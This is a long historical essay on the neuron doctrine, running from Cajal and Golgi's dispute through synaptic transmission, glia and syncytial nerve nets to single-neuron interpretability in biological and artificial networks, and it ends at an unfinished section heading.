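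The lecture infuriated Cajal. In his autobiography, which Bock quotes, he accused Golgi of pride and of not even alluding to the work that others had published since the 1880s. The printed lecture doesn't support this. A good part of it discusses Apáthy, Bethe, Donaggio and Nissl, and Golgi called Cajal's results with reduced silver the finest on the subject.

Cajal lectured the next day and argued mainly from the shape of axon endings. Baskets and climbing fibres greatly increase the area over which two cells touch. He thought such a large contact area made no sense if the cells were continuous, presumably because a single join would then be enough. He had also used at least five neurofibril stains, including Bethe's, to look for joins, and had never found one as clear as the free endings.

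Ramón y Cajal did not claim to be certain that neurons were separate cells. He said a future stain might reveal fine filaments that bind them together as creepers bind the trees of a tropical forest. He understood the appeal of a continuous network, which would make the brain much easier to analyse, but saw no reason to expect nature to be convenient. In 1907 he added that such a discovery would invalidate only a couple of paragraphs across some books and 180 monographs, because his maps of pathways and descriptions of cell types would remain correct whichever theory won. That is true of the routes he traced, but less true of the arrows he drew along them to show the direction of signals.

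### Where a nerve fibre comes from

The opposing theory Cajal had in mind in 1907 was the chain theory. Its supporters, including Bethe, thought that a nerve fibre formed when a row of cells along its future path fused, and that it connected with the spinal cord only later. If so, an axon would be the product of many cells, even if adult neurons were separate from one another. The best evidence for the theory came from cut nerves. When experimenters kept the two stumps apart, the outer one often contained new fibres three or four months later, although it seemed to have no connection with the spinal cord.

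Cajal traced this result to another stain that left some fibres uncoloured. The chain theorists had used osmic acid, which colours a new fibre only after it has acquired a myelin sheath. With reduced silver, he and the Romanian neurologist Gheorghe Marinesco found many pale fibres without myelin that had crossed the scar, some of them by long detours. In young animals, fibres began to sprout from the inner stump within two or three days of the cut, before the sheath cells that supposedly built them had started to multiply. By July 1907 Anton Dohrn, a leading chain theorist, had changed sides.

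All this evidence came from dead tissue, so anatomists had to infer growth from still images. In 1907 the American embryologist Ross Harrison watched it in living tissue. He took frog embryos that had not yet formed nerve fibres and cut out small pieces of the neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord. He put each piece in a drop of frog lymph hanging from a glass cover slip. The lymph clotted, and the tissue stayed alive for days. Harrison saw fibres grow out of the tissue into the clot, each with a tip that kept changing shape as it advanced. Pieces of other embryonic tissue produced no such fibres. He published a full account in 1910.

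The clot contained neither a chain of cells nor a ready-made bridge for a fibre to follow, so a nerve fibre needs neither to form. Cajal had also found evidence in embryos, where fibres might grow differently. He stained chick embryos after 60 hours of incubation and saw nerve cells whose fibres ended in a similar enlarged tip, with no trace of a chain. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a strong case that the axon is an outgrowth of one cell, but they do not rule out Golgi's other objection, that fibres which grow separately may fuse when they arrive.

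### Dendritic spines

A dispute over dendritic spines shows how an anatomist could test whether a structure was an artefact. In 1890 Cajal found that the pyramidal cells of the cerebral cortex have spines like those of Purkinje cells, and he came to think that axons make contact there. At first only Golgi's stain and a close variant showed the spines. Kölliker, who had helped Cajal in Berlin, thought they were needles of silver chromate on the cell's surface. Yuste (2015), in *The discovery of dendritic spines by Cajal*, finds this doubt understandable, because the stain is erratic and Cajal himself dismissed some other swellings on dendrites as artefacts.

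A stain without silver could help show whether the spines were real. In 1895 an anatomist named Meyer reported that methylene blue, a dye that can colour whole nerve cells, did not show any spines. *The dendritic spine story* (DeFelipe, 2015) describes how Cajal repeated Meyer's procedure and found that it left the dendrites too pale for any spine to be visible. Cajal then improved the procedure, partly with a fixing step that Bethe had introduced, and in 1896 he reported that the spines appeared. This was much better evidence than more Golgi slides would have been, because methylene blue cannot leave silver crystals.

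Cajal's second good argument was the location of the spines. They grew on the same parts of the dendrites in every animal he studied, and never on the cell body or the first stretch of the axon. If they were crystals that had formed by accident, they should have appeared in those places too.

Golgi drew spines in 1901, apparently for the first time, but did not mention them in the text. In his Nobel lecture he did not accept them as evidence that dendrites receive signals, because axons and glia, the non-nervous cells of the brain, have similar bumps. He was also unimpressed by the many papers on how spines change during sleep and waking. His caution about those papers was fair, but his main reason was weak, because a structure can occur in several places and still have a function in one of them.

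Even anatomists who accepted that the spines were real disagreed about what they were. Bethe drew them much as Cajal did, but took them for the starting points of a network between the cells. Held thought they were fragments of axon endings, incompletely stained and fused with the dendrite. In 1929 he still defended a network that linked pyramidal cells in this way.

Cajal answered him in 1933, aged 81, in *¿Neuronismo o reticularismo?*, a long defence of the doctrine. He pointed out that neurofibril stains colour the finest axon endings but never the spines of pyramidal or Purkinje cells. If spines were pieces of axon, the stains should colour at least some of them. Cajal seems to have changed his mind about this evidence, because the earlier arguments for spines that Yuste lists include the claim that neurofibril stains can colour them.

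In 1933 Cajal still relied on the light microscope and on stains much like those he had used in 1906. It is therefore hard to see how his book of that year could have settled the question, although Bock quotes the view that it did. DeFelipe quotes Cajal lamenting the "insurmountable difficulties" of analysing the junctions of the cortex. Two days before he died in October 1934, Cajal wrote to advise his pupil Lorente de Nó to pay attention to the spines, whose necks sometimes stain too lightly to see.

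### A gap of 20 nanometres

No improvement in staining could have settled the main question, because of the way light behaves. The smallest distance at which a light microscope can separate two points is roughly

*d = λ / (2 × NA)*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 550 nanometres and a very good oil lens with an aperture of 1.4, *d* is 550 / 2.8, or about 200 nanometres. The gap of about 20 nanometres between two nerve cells is a tenth of that.

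Higher magnification doesn't help, because it enlarges the blur along with the gap. At 1,000 times, the gap would be 0.02 millimetres wide in the image, but the blur at each edge would be about 0.2 millimetres wide. Separating the two membranes with the same aperture would require light with a wavelength of 2.8 × 20 = 56 nanometres, which both air and glass absorb.

Two cells that touched and two cells that had fused could look the same under the microscope, so each side had to argue from other evidence, such as the shape of an ending or the path of a thread. Cajal's reduced silver slides often showed a space between an axon ending and the next cell, but much of that space was unstained axon. The stain colours a ring of neurofibrils inside the ending and leaves the rest of the ending clear.

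Electron microscopes can show finer detail than light microscopes because electrons have a far shorter wavelength than light. By the 1950s biologists could cut and preserve tissue well enough to see details of a few nanometres with them, and several groups looked at nerve junctions at about the same time. Eduardo De Robertis worked in Montevideo with Clemente Estable, a former pupil of Cajal, and in 1954 they described separate membranes on the two sides of a junction. De Robertis then moved to Seattle, where he and Stanley Bennett studied the nerve clusters of frogs and the nerve cord of earthworms.

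In 1955, Sanford Palay and George Palade published an especially clear picture of an axon ending on a nerve cell in the abducens nucleus, which controls one of the eye muscles. Each cell had its own complete membrane, with a gap of about 20 nanometres between them. The membranes were thicker at the junction, and the axon ending contained many small sacs called vesicles. *Studying zebrafish nervous system structure and function in health and disease* notes that vesicles, like the gap, are well below the resolution limit of light microscopy.

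Electron micrographs ended the case for continuity as the general rule, but biologists have since found exceptions. Channels connect the insides of some neurons, and *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* describes a comb jelly with a truly continuous nerve net. Electron microscopy confirmed only that adult nerve cells are separate, and Guillery stresses that the doctrine claims more than that. A picture of dead tissue cannot show which way a signal travels or whether a neuron works as a unit.

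The new microscope also supported some of what the network side had seen. In 1956 Ralph Wyckoff and John Young found that axon endings cover the motor cells of the spinal cord very densely. Held, who wrongly believed that the endings fused with the cell, had drawn them this densely in 1897, as had Leopold Auerbach in 1898. Supporters of the neuron doctrine, including Young, had dismissed those drawings as artefacts because they trusted the reduced silver stains, which showed only scattered endings. The English anatomist George Gray later helped to explain the difference. Only some endings in the spinal cord contain the ring of neurofibrils that the silver stains, and in the cortex the method stains almost no endings.

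Gray had turned to the cortex in the late 1950s because nobody knew where its junctions were. In 1959 he showed that axons do end on dendritic spines, as Cajal had proposed. He also found two kinds of junction: at those on spines, the receiving membrane was thicker than the axon's, while at most of those on cell bodies the two membranes were about equally thick. Later work linked the first kind mainly to excitation and the second to inhibition. Where the tissue had torn, the thickened part of the receiving membrane remained attached to the axon ending, so the two cells were separate but firmly stuck together. Cajal had suggested something similar in his Nobel lecture, describing a "granular cement" between neurons.

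Gray had not used Golgi's stain, so the spines he saw might not have been the same structures as those on Cajal's slides. The silver chromate in Golgi's stain fills a cell so densely that it hides the junctions under an electron microscope. In 1977 Alfonso Fairén and colleagues introduced a method for replacing the silver in a stained cell with fine particles of gold. According to DeFelipe, this method gave the first direct proof that the spines of Golgi-stained neurons form synapses.

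## 1897 to 2025: what the neuron as unit helped to discover and what it left out

If nerve cells are separate, something has to carry a signal from one to the next. Physiologists took about half a century to find out what does. A continuous network would need no such carrier, because an impulse could run through it as it runs along a nerve. Bechtel (2023) argues in *Minding the gap* that physiologists had nothing to explain until they accepted that neurons are separate.

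In the 1870s, before the neuron doctrine, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond was already discussing how a nerve excites a muscle. He thought only two explanations were worth considering, an electrical effect or a stimulating chemical. The neuron doctrine extended the problem to every junction in the brain and spinal cord.

### The synapse

The English physiologist Charles Sherrington named the junction between nerve cells in 1897, in a part of Michael Foster's *Textbook of Physiology* that he wrote with Foster. They wrote that the tip of an axon branch touches the next cell but is not continuous with it, and proposed the word "synapsis", from the Greek for "clasp". They also mentioned a suggestion that the signal might change in nature as it crosses the break, but considered it unproven.

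Sherrington accepted that neurons are separate cells mainly because of how reflexes behave, according to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*. A signal takes longer to pass through the spinal cord than the length of its path would explain. Two stimuli too weak to cause a reflex separately can cause one together, and stimulating one nerve can suppress a reflex that another nerve sets off. All this is hard to explain if the pathway is one continuous conductor, but much easier if the signal has to pass through junctions with properties of their own.

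This argument does not quite prove that the cells are separate, because a very thin bridge between them might also delay or block a signal. In a passage from his 1906 book that DeFelipe quotes, Sherrington left open whether a membrane separates one neuron from the next.

### Adrian's recordings of single fibres

A nerve is a bundle of many fibres, so an electrode on it picks up their combined activity. In Cambridge, Keith Lucas and his student Edgar Adrian had concluded that a nerve responds fully or not at all. Their evidence, described in The Transmitter's *The neural code at 100* (2026), was that a current applied to a motor nerve made the muscle contract only if it exceeded a minimum strength, and stronger currents had no greater effect. It was less clear whether sensory fibres behaved the same way, because nobody could record from a single one.

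Adrian and Yngve Zotterman, a 27-year-old trainee, managed it on 3 November 1925. They attached electrodes to the sensory nerve of a frog muscle and stretched the muscle, which excites sensory endings inside it. A vacuum-tube amplifier strengthened the signal, and a capillary electrometer recorded it on a photographic plate. At first the trace was an erratic wave. They then cut away strips of the muscle, leaving fewer and fewer fibres active, until the trace became a regular series of identical impulses. Garson (2015), in *The Birth of Information in the Brain*, quotes a letter in which Adrian compared it to a beating heart.

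The papers that followed in 1926 showed that the impulses in such fibres are always the same size, that a heavier load on the muscle produces more of them per second, and that the rate falls if the load stays constant. A single fibre can therefore signal how strongly something is pulling on the muscle.

Adrian now had direct evidence that a single fibre carries its own signal, which the anatomists of 1891 had lacked. But it was a sensory fibre outside the brain, and the experiment could not show whether the brain uses single fibres or only the pattern across many.

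Garson stresses that the recordings also changed how physiologists talked. Adrian rarely used words such as "information" and "message" for what nerves do before 1926, but he used them often afterwards. Garson connects this change with the vacuum tube, which armies had used in the First World War to detect and amplify radio signals. Alexander Forbes, a Harvard physiologist who had served as a naval radio engineer, persuaded Adrian to try the tube. The neuron doctrine gave Adrian a reason to want recordings from one fibre, but he could not have made them without amplifying the signal with the tube.

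### Chemical transmission

Most physiologists who recorded electrical impulses assumed that the current in one cell simply set off a current in the next. Researchers who studied drugs had reasons to doubt this. In the nineteenth century, Claude Bernard had given rabbits curare, an arrow poison. Stimulating a nerve then no longer made the muscle contract, but stimulating the muscle directly still did, so the poison had to act where nerve and muscle meet.

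In 1904 Thomas Elliott, a student in Cambridge, proposed that some nerves release adrenaline at their endings. Adrenaline had the same effects as stimulating those nerves, even after the nerves had degenerated. Walter Dixon tested a similar idea in 1907. He stimulated the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, for half an hour, then applied an extract of that heart to a second heart, whose contractions weakened. Dixon later said he gave up the subject because everyone was sceptical. In 1914 Henry Dale, a pharmacologist in London, found that acetylcholine has the same effects as many nerves, including the vagus, but he had no evidence that animals produce it.

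Otto Loewi's experiment of 1921 was much like Dixon's. He placed two frog hearts in salt solution, one with its vagus nerve attached and one without. When he stimulated the nerve, the first heart slowed. He then moved some of its solution to the second heart, which also slowed. Only the solution had passed between the hearts, so the nerve must have released a chemical into it.

Many attempts to repeat this failed, including some of Loewi's own. One reason is that an enzyme destroys acetylcholine, though more slowly in the cold. Another is that the frog's vagus contains both fibres that speed up the heart and fibres that slow it, and the slowing fibres have a significant effect only in winter.

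Dale returned to the question after he and Harold Dudley found acetylcholine in the spleens of oxen and horses. Dale's colleague Wilhelm Feldberg had a sensitive test for acetylcholine that used a strip of leech muscle in a bath with a drug that blocks the enzyme that breaks it down. The muscle responded about four times as strongly to fluid collected from a cat's sweat glands or a stomach after nerve stimulation as to fluid collected before it. Loewi and Dale shared the Nobel Prize in 1936.

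Supporters of electrical transmission accepted this for the heart but thought chemicals were too slow for the brain. A signal crosses a synapse in one or two milliseconds. The Australian physiologist John Eccles and his colleague Brown had measured a delay of 100 to 160 milliseconds between stimulating the vagus nerve and the heart's response. The objection was reasonable, but the heart was a poor model for other junctions. Acetylcholine slows the heart through a chain of reactions inside its cells, whereas in skeletal muscle it directly opens a channel in the membrane.

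Eccles eventually refuted his own electrical theory of transmission. The theory had trouble explaining inhibition, because a current spreading from an active cell would normally excite its neighbour. Eccles proposed an arrangement of cells that could reverse this effect, but it should have produced some excitation before the inhibition. In the early 1950s, he and his colleagues inserted glass tubes with tips less than a micrometre wide into motor neurons in the spinal cords of cats. When they stimulated a nerve that inhibits those neurons, they recorded only inhibition. Eccles accepted that transmission in the spinal cord was chemical, and most of the remaining critics of chemical transmission soon did too.

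*Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* gives much of the credit to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had urged Eccles to state his theory precisely enough to be proved wrong. This undervalues the glass electrodes, since Eccles could not have tested the prediction without them.

Physiologists now know that an impulse reaching the axon's ending opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium triggers the release of packets of a chemical transmitter, which binds to receptors on the next cell and changes that cell's voltage. The junction can excite or inhibit the next cell, depending on the receptors. This mechanism explains several properties that Sherrington inferred from reflexes.

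The idea that neurons are separate cells made this discovery possible but did not lead directly to it. Both camps accepted the neuron doctrine, and those who knew the most about electrical impulses saw the least need for a further process. The people who found that process came from pharmacology and worked mainly on glands, hearts and other muscles.

### Electrical synapses

A few years after Eccles changed his mind, Edwin Furshpan and David Potter found an electrical synapse. In work published in 1959, they recorded current passing directly from one cell to another at a junction between giant nerve fibres in the crayfish. Researchers soon found similar junctions in fish. Using electron microscopy, researchers identified the structures responsible, called gap junctions, which are clusters of channels that ions flow through. Each of the two cells contributes half of every channel.

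Faber and Pereda (2018), in *Two Forms of Electrical Transmission Between Neurons*, describe how strongly such a junction links two cells. Their measure is the coupling coefficient *k*, the voltage change in the second cell divided by the change in the first. For a steady voltage it is

*k = V₂ / V₁ = gⱼ / (gⱼ + g₂)*

where *gⱼ* is the conductance of the junction (how easily current flows through it) and *g₂* is the conductance of the second cell's membrane. If the membrane conducts nine times as well as the junction, *k* is 0.1, and a steady change of 20 millivolts in the first cell produces 2 millivolts in the second. A brief impulse loses more of its height on the way, because the second cell's membrane takes time to charge.

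Gap junctions fit neither side of the old dispute well. Each cell keeps its own membrane, as Cajal believed, but the insides of the two cells are connected. Most gap junctions carry current both ways, so Cajal's law of dynamic polarisation does not apply to them. The crayfish junction is an exception. It lets positive current through in only one direction, so an impulse can cross from the first fibre to the second but not back, as the law requires, although no chemical is involved.

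Some neurons affect each other electrically without any channels between them. An active cell creates an electric field in the fluid around it, which can change the voltage across a neighbour's membrane. The effect is usually weak but is strong where the surrounding tissue resists current, as it does at the baskets of fibres around Purkinje cells. Cajal used these baskets in 1888 as his best evidence that axons end freely. He was right about the anatomy, but the fibres there can inhibit the Purkinje cell through their electric field as well as through chemical synapses.

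### Dendrites, diffuse signals and glia

Dynamic polarisation also failed for many chemical synapses. Michael Kidd used the electron microscope to study amacrine cells in the retina, most of which have no axon, and found that their dendrites form synapses onto other dendrites. George Gray found axons that end on other axons in the spinal cord, and physiologists later showed that impulses can start in dendrites. An anatomist therefore can't assume that a dendrite only receives signals.

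Chemical signals can spread beyond a single junction. Around 1930 Walter Cannon and Zénon Bacq cut the nerves to the hearts of cats and stimulated sympathetic nerves elsewhere in the body. The animals' blood pressure rose, but only while blood could flow from the stimulated muscles, so a substance from the muscles was acting on distant organs. Some neurons in the brain similarly release transmitters such as dopamine and serotonin into the surrounding fluid, where they can reach many cells, and a wiring diagram that shows only synapses omits this signaling.

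A review of the brain's chemical anatomy in *Brain Structure and Function* calls the views of Golgi and Cajal highly complementary. That is generous to Golgi, since chemicals can spread between separate cells without the diffuse network he proposed. But this spread does give some support to his idea that nerve cells often act in groups.

Glia are harder to fit into the doctrine because they are not neurons. They include astrocytes, which help control the fluid around neurons; oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in myelin; and microglia, the brain's immune cells. Astrocytes take up transmitters from synapses and can release some of their own. Neurons also form synapses on the cells that develop into oligodendrocytes, which *The Gliocentric Brain* calls an obvious contradiction of the neuron doctrine.

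The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuron doctrine* (2017) includes the idea that understanding the activity of neurons is enough to understand the brain. Synapses on glia are a serious problem for that version of the doctrine, but not for the claim that each neuron is a separate cell.

By 2005 there were enough such exceptions for a general reassessment. In *The Neuron Doctrine, Redux*, published in *Science*, Bullock, Bennett and colleagues (2005) argued that the doctrine could not account for important parts of how the brain processes information. They listed gap junctions, slow electrical potentials, impulses that start in dendrites, chemicals that modulate many cells, transmitter release outside synapses, and exchanges between neurons and glia. Michael Bennett had himself helped to discover electrical synapses in fish.

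Everything on that list concerns function. Bullock and his colleagues were attacking the claim that the neuron is the brain's unit of information processing, which had also been the weakest part of the doctrine in 1891. Their list gave no reason to think that nerve cells are generally continuous with one another. Two later discoveries bear more directly on whether they are.

### A continuous nerve net and tubes between dendrites

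In 2023 Burkhardt and colleagues published *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, a study of the comb jelly *Mnemiopsis leidyi*. Comb jellies are transparent sea animals whose ancestors split off from those of most other animals very early. The researchers froze a one-day-old animal under high pressure to preserve its fine structure, imaged it slice by slice with an electron microscope, and reconstructed five neurons of the net beneath its skin. A single continuous membrane enclosed all five, and there were no synapses or gap junctions between them.

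They checked this by injecting a dye that spreads through membranes into one cell of a two-cell embryo. Most of the dye stayed in the half of the body that grew from the injected cell, but some appeared in nerve-net cells throughout the animal. The continuity is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the microscopy.

So a nervous system can contain the kind of network that reticular theory described. But the rest of this animal's nervous system is different. Some sensory cells signal to the net through chemical synapses, and the net signals the same way to the cells that move the animal's combs. It is unclear whether the net's cells fuse or never fully separate when they divide.

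The first study covered only one species at an early stage of life. *Revisiting nerve nets*, a 2026 review, cites later work that found continuous nets in comb jellies, including a second net in another part of the body. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, a 2023 response to the original finding, considers such nets rare specialisations that probably evolved later, and argues that most signalling is still chemical. It also holds that comb jellies evolved neurons independently of other animals. If so, their nerve net, though an exception to the neuron doctrine, is poor evidence about the human brain.

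The other discovery was in mammals. In 2025 Chang and colleagues reported thin tubes between the dendrites of neighbouring neurons in mouse and human cortex, which they called dendritic nanotubes. *Snapshot on Cell-to-Cell Communication Nanotubes* reports that the tubes are on average three micrometres long and less than 400 nanometres wide, and that each lasts a few hours. Calcium ions, small molecules and amyloid-beta, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease, can pass from cell to cell through the tubes.

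The tubes appear to be closed, unlike the joined dendrites in Gerlach's network. *Nanotubular networks in the aging brain* reports that electron microscopy showed short contacts with closed ends, where the membranes touch without opening into each other. It is therefore puzzling how large molecules get across, and *Breaking cellular boundaries* cautions that nobody has directly seen material pass through an open tube of this kind. On present evidence, the neurons remain separate cells, but the tubes add a route between dendrites that bypasses synapses, which is a further exception to dynamic polarisation.

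The function of the tubes is less clear. In mice bred to develop plaques like those of Alzheimer's disease, the tubes became more common before the plaques appeared and less common later. The researchers compared mice of different ages, so this does not show whether the change helps cause the disease or results from it.

### Did the doctrine delay work on glia and electrical synapses?

The neuron doctrine can be a claim about what causes things in the brain or a decision about what to study. McGuire (2025), in *Thinking About Neuron Doctrines*, separates the two and points out that someone can organise research around neurons without believing that only neurons matter. Discoveries about astrocytes might refute the causal claim, but if the doctrine delayed those discoveries, it probably did so by directing researchers' attention elsewhere.

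Some evidence suggests this happened to glia. Kettenmann, Ugursu and colleagues (2025), in *The Concept of Neuroglia*, show that anatomists knew a good deal about glia by about 1900, but that their study had become separate from mainstream research on neurons. *Glial Diversity and Evolution* says research on glia then declined as the discovery of action potentials, synapses and transmitters drew attention to neurons. *The Gliocentric Brain* goes further and blames adherence to the neuron doctrine for holding back understanding of glia.

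Tools also mattered. *From the Cajal alumni Achúcarro and Río-Hortega* describes how anatomists had to test many combinations of fixatives and metals before a stain showed microglia completely, in 1919. The neuron doctrine does not seem to have barred the study of glia. Nicolás Achúcarro and Pío del Río-Hortega, who were central to the staining work, both came from Cajal's school, and the early authorities on glia included Hans Held, who opposed the doctrine, and Michael von Lenhossék, who supported it.

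I expect that tools and attention reinforced each other during the later decline, because electrodes and amplifiers revealed much about neurons but little about cells that do not fire impulses.

The case against the doctrine is weaker for electrical synapses. Many physiologists who believed in separate neurons expected electrical transmission, so the doctrine can hardly have stopped them from looking for it. They needed electrodes fine enough to record from inside a cell, which became available only in the late 1940s. Furshpan and Potter published their result about ten years later.

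If an idea delayed acceptance of electrical transmission between neurons, it was more likely the successful theory of chemical transmission. In 1954 Paul Fatt, who had helped to establish the chemical theory, described direct electrical connections between cells as possible but unlikely. Faber and Pereda write that electrical transmission has regained recognition only in recent years. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* raises the possibility that opinion would have developed differently if Furshpan and Taro Furukawa had published their evidence of electrical inhibition in fish before Eccles did his test. Eccles gave up the electrical theory because he could not explain inhibition with it, and their work supplied an electrical mechanism.

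Guillery would keep the doctrine as a tool for tracing long pathways, but he denies that it describes "what nerve cells in general are really like". A motor neuron in the spinal cord fits the doctrine well because its dendrites receive signals and its one long axon carries them to a muscle, but an amacrine cell has no axon and sends signals from its dendrites.

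## 1943 to 2020: the neuron as a unit of meaning, in brains and in artificial networks

Cajal argued that nerve cells are separate, and Adrian showed that a single nerve fibre carries its own signal. Neither result implies that the signal means something we could put into words. The idea that it does grew out of a 1943 logical theory of nerve nets and recordings from single cells in the eye and the visual cortex. By 1972 the name "neuron doctrine" had come to refer to this idea, and people who study artificial networks have mostly argued about this version.

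### McCulloch and Pitts's logical neuron

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts assumed without argument that neurons are separate cells. They modeled the nervous system as a net of cells in which every synapse joins the axon of one cell to the body of another. They added five simplifying assumptions. A neuron fires completely or not at all. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same time. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse stops a neuron from firing. The structure of the net never changes.

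Under these rules, a neuron with two inputs and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs fire, so it computes a logical "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes an "or". Artificial neurons descend from this design. In modern terms, McCulloch and Pitts's neuron has a weight of 1 for each excitatory input, a bias that encodes the threshold, and a non-linear function that jumps from 0 to 1. Later designers let the weights take any value and replaced the jump with smoother functions or with ReLU. They also dropped the assumption that the net never changes, because training changes it.

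Because these neurons either fire or don't, we can treat each firing as a statement that is true or false. One of the two men had long regarded a neuron's response as equivalent to the proposition that its proper stimulus had occurred. They illustrated this with an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. In their net, the neuron for "heat" fires if a heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if a cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The neuron for "cold" fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. So the "heat" neuron can fire when nothing hot has touched the skin, and what makes it fire depends on the wiring that leads into it.

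McCulloch and Pitts proved that in any net without loops, one can write each neuron's firing as a logical expression about the earlier firing of the input cells. That gives every neuron a meaning of sorts. But for a neuron many steps from the senses, the expression could be pages long, and the theory doesn't require it to match any human concept.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea that real neurons have meanings that can be stated briefly to the early 1950s. In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina that respond to dots on a contrasting background. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to lines of a particular orientation and width.

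Also in 1959, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, including McCulloch and Pitts, reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding best to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that he and Keffer Hartline, who had both recorded from such cells, at first believed little of this. Barlow came to describe the cells as performing "feature extraction", which engineers were then beginning to see as a first step in recognising complex patterns.

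In 1972 Barlow put his view into five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*, which has the subtitle "A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?". In short, they are:

1. To understand what the nervous system does, one should study the interactions of cells, not anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
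3. Experience and development match each neuron's "trigger feature" to patterns that recur in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

The fourth dogma goes furthest beyond McCulloch and Pitts because it limits how long a neuron's description can be. Under this dogma, a scene would activate several neurons at once, much as a sentence contains several words. The dogma doesn't require a "grandmother neuron", a single cell that fires only for one's grandmother.

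One way to look for Barlow's high-level cells was to study binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the person perceives the two alternately, although neither picture changes. A neuron whose firing follows the perception rather than the pictures would be a good candidate for such a cell. *The neuron doctrine of binocular rivalry* (2013) calls the search for neurons whose firing correlates with specific percepts the "holy grail" of neurophysiologists since 1972.

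The best-known evidence for Barlow's view came in 2005 from patients who had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a neuron that responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. These responses are hard to explain without something like a concept. But the researchers could show each patient only about a hundred pictures at a time, so a neuron that responded to one person might also respond to many things they didn't test.

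### The population doctrine

Other neuroscientists think the unit of meaning is the joint activity of many neurons. A classic case is the monkey motor cortex, which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues studied in the 1980s. Each neuron there fires fastest when the arm moves in the neuron's preferred direction, and its firing rate falls gradually as the movement turns away from that direction, roughly as the cosine of the angle.

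Suppose four such neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the arm moves at 30°. Their firing rates change from rest by 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The direction can't be determined from any one neuron's rate; the first, for example, would fire equally fast at −30°. But if we draw an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, scale it by the neuron's change in rate and add the four arrows, the sum has components 1.73 and 1 and points at exactly 30°.

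The motor neurons each have a preferred direction, but in other areas a neuron's responses can seem to follow no clear pattern. In 2013 Valerio Mante and colleagues reported on monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. Single neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to mixtures of colour, motion and the monkey's upcoming choice, but these variables had separate directions in the neurons' joint activity. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) cites several more studies in which researchers could accurately read task information from groups of neurons with little individual selectivity.

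Yuste argued in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, also from 2015, that the single-neuron view owed a lot to its tools, since anatomists had stained neurons and physiologists had recorded from them one at a time. Newer methods record from many neurons at once, and he proposed that ensembles of neurons can be physiological units. In 2019 Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham called populations the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Two years later Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden set out the "population doctrine" systematically. They treat the firing rates of *n* neurons as one point in an *n*-dimensional space and study directions, surfaces and movements in that space.

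Much of this evidence comes from decoding, and the fact that scientists can decode information from a population of neurons does not prove that the brain uses it. If the brain does, some later neuron may well respond selectively to the pattern that carries the information. McCulloch and Pitts had shown that one can construct a single neuron that fires exactly when any chosen pattern of firing and silence occurs across a net, except complete silence. So both doctrines could be right about different stages of the same pathway.

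### Distributed representation and the cat neuron

Researchers working on artificial networks had the same disagreement. In a 1986 chapter with James McClelland and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton described distributed representation, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern over many artificial neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off neurons can represent ten things if each thing has its own neuron, but they can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns. But two patterns shown at once can be mistaken for a third.

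In the same year, Paul Smolensky asked whether a network described by its patterns instead of its neurons would follow the same kind of laws. In an early form of the privileged-basis argument, he found that the two descriptions are exactly equivalent in a linear network, but that a non-linear step breaks the equivalence.

Hinton also co-wrote a 1986 paper with Rumelhart and Ronald Williams that popularized backpropagation as a way to train networks. Mueller and colleagues consider it arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, because the three researchers inspected every neuron and weight. One of their networks had to detect whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. It learned weights that were equal and opposite on the two sides of the middle, so the inputs to each hidden neuron cancelled out whenever the row was symmetrical. This neuron-level explanation is very clear,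 but the network had only two hidden neurons.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) ran a much larger experiment with grandmother neurons explicitly in mind. They trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct its input from a sparse code, using unlabeled frames from ten million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. They then tested each neuron as a face detector by choosing the best of 20 thresholds on its activation and counting how many test images it correctly sorted into faces and other things.

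The best neuron for detecting faces was right 81.7% of the time. Another, which became famous as the cat neuron, was right 74.8% of the time for cat faces. Always answering "no" would have been right 64.8% of the time in both tests, and the best of 100,000 simple filters taken from the training images reached 74% for faces and about 67% for cats. When the researchers removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned from seeing faces.

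The cat neuron was therefore a real but mediocre detector. Its scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best neuron and threshold using the same images they scored it on. They compared the neuron with filters on the raw pixels, but did not check whether a combination of neurons would have detected cats better than any single one.

### Neurons against random directions

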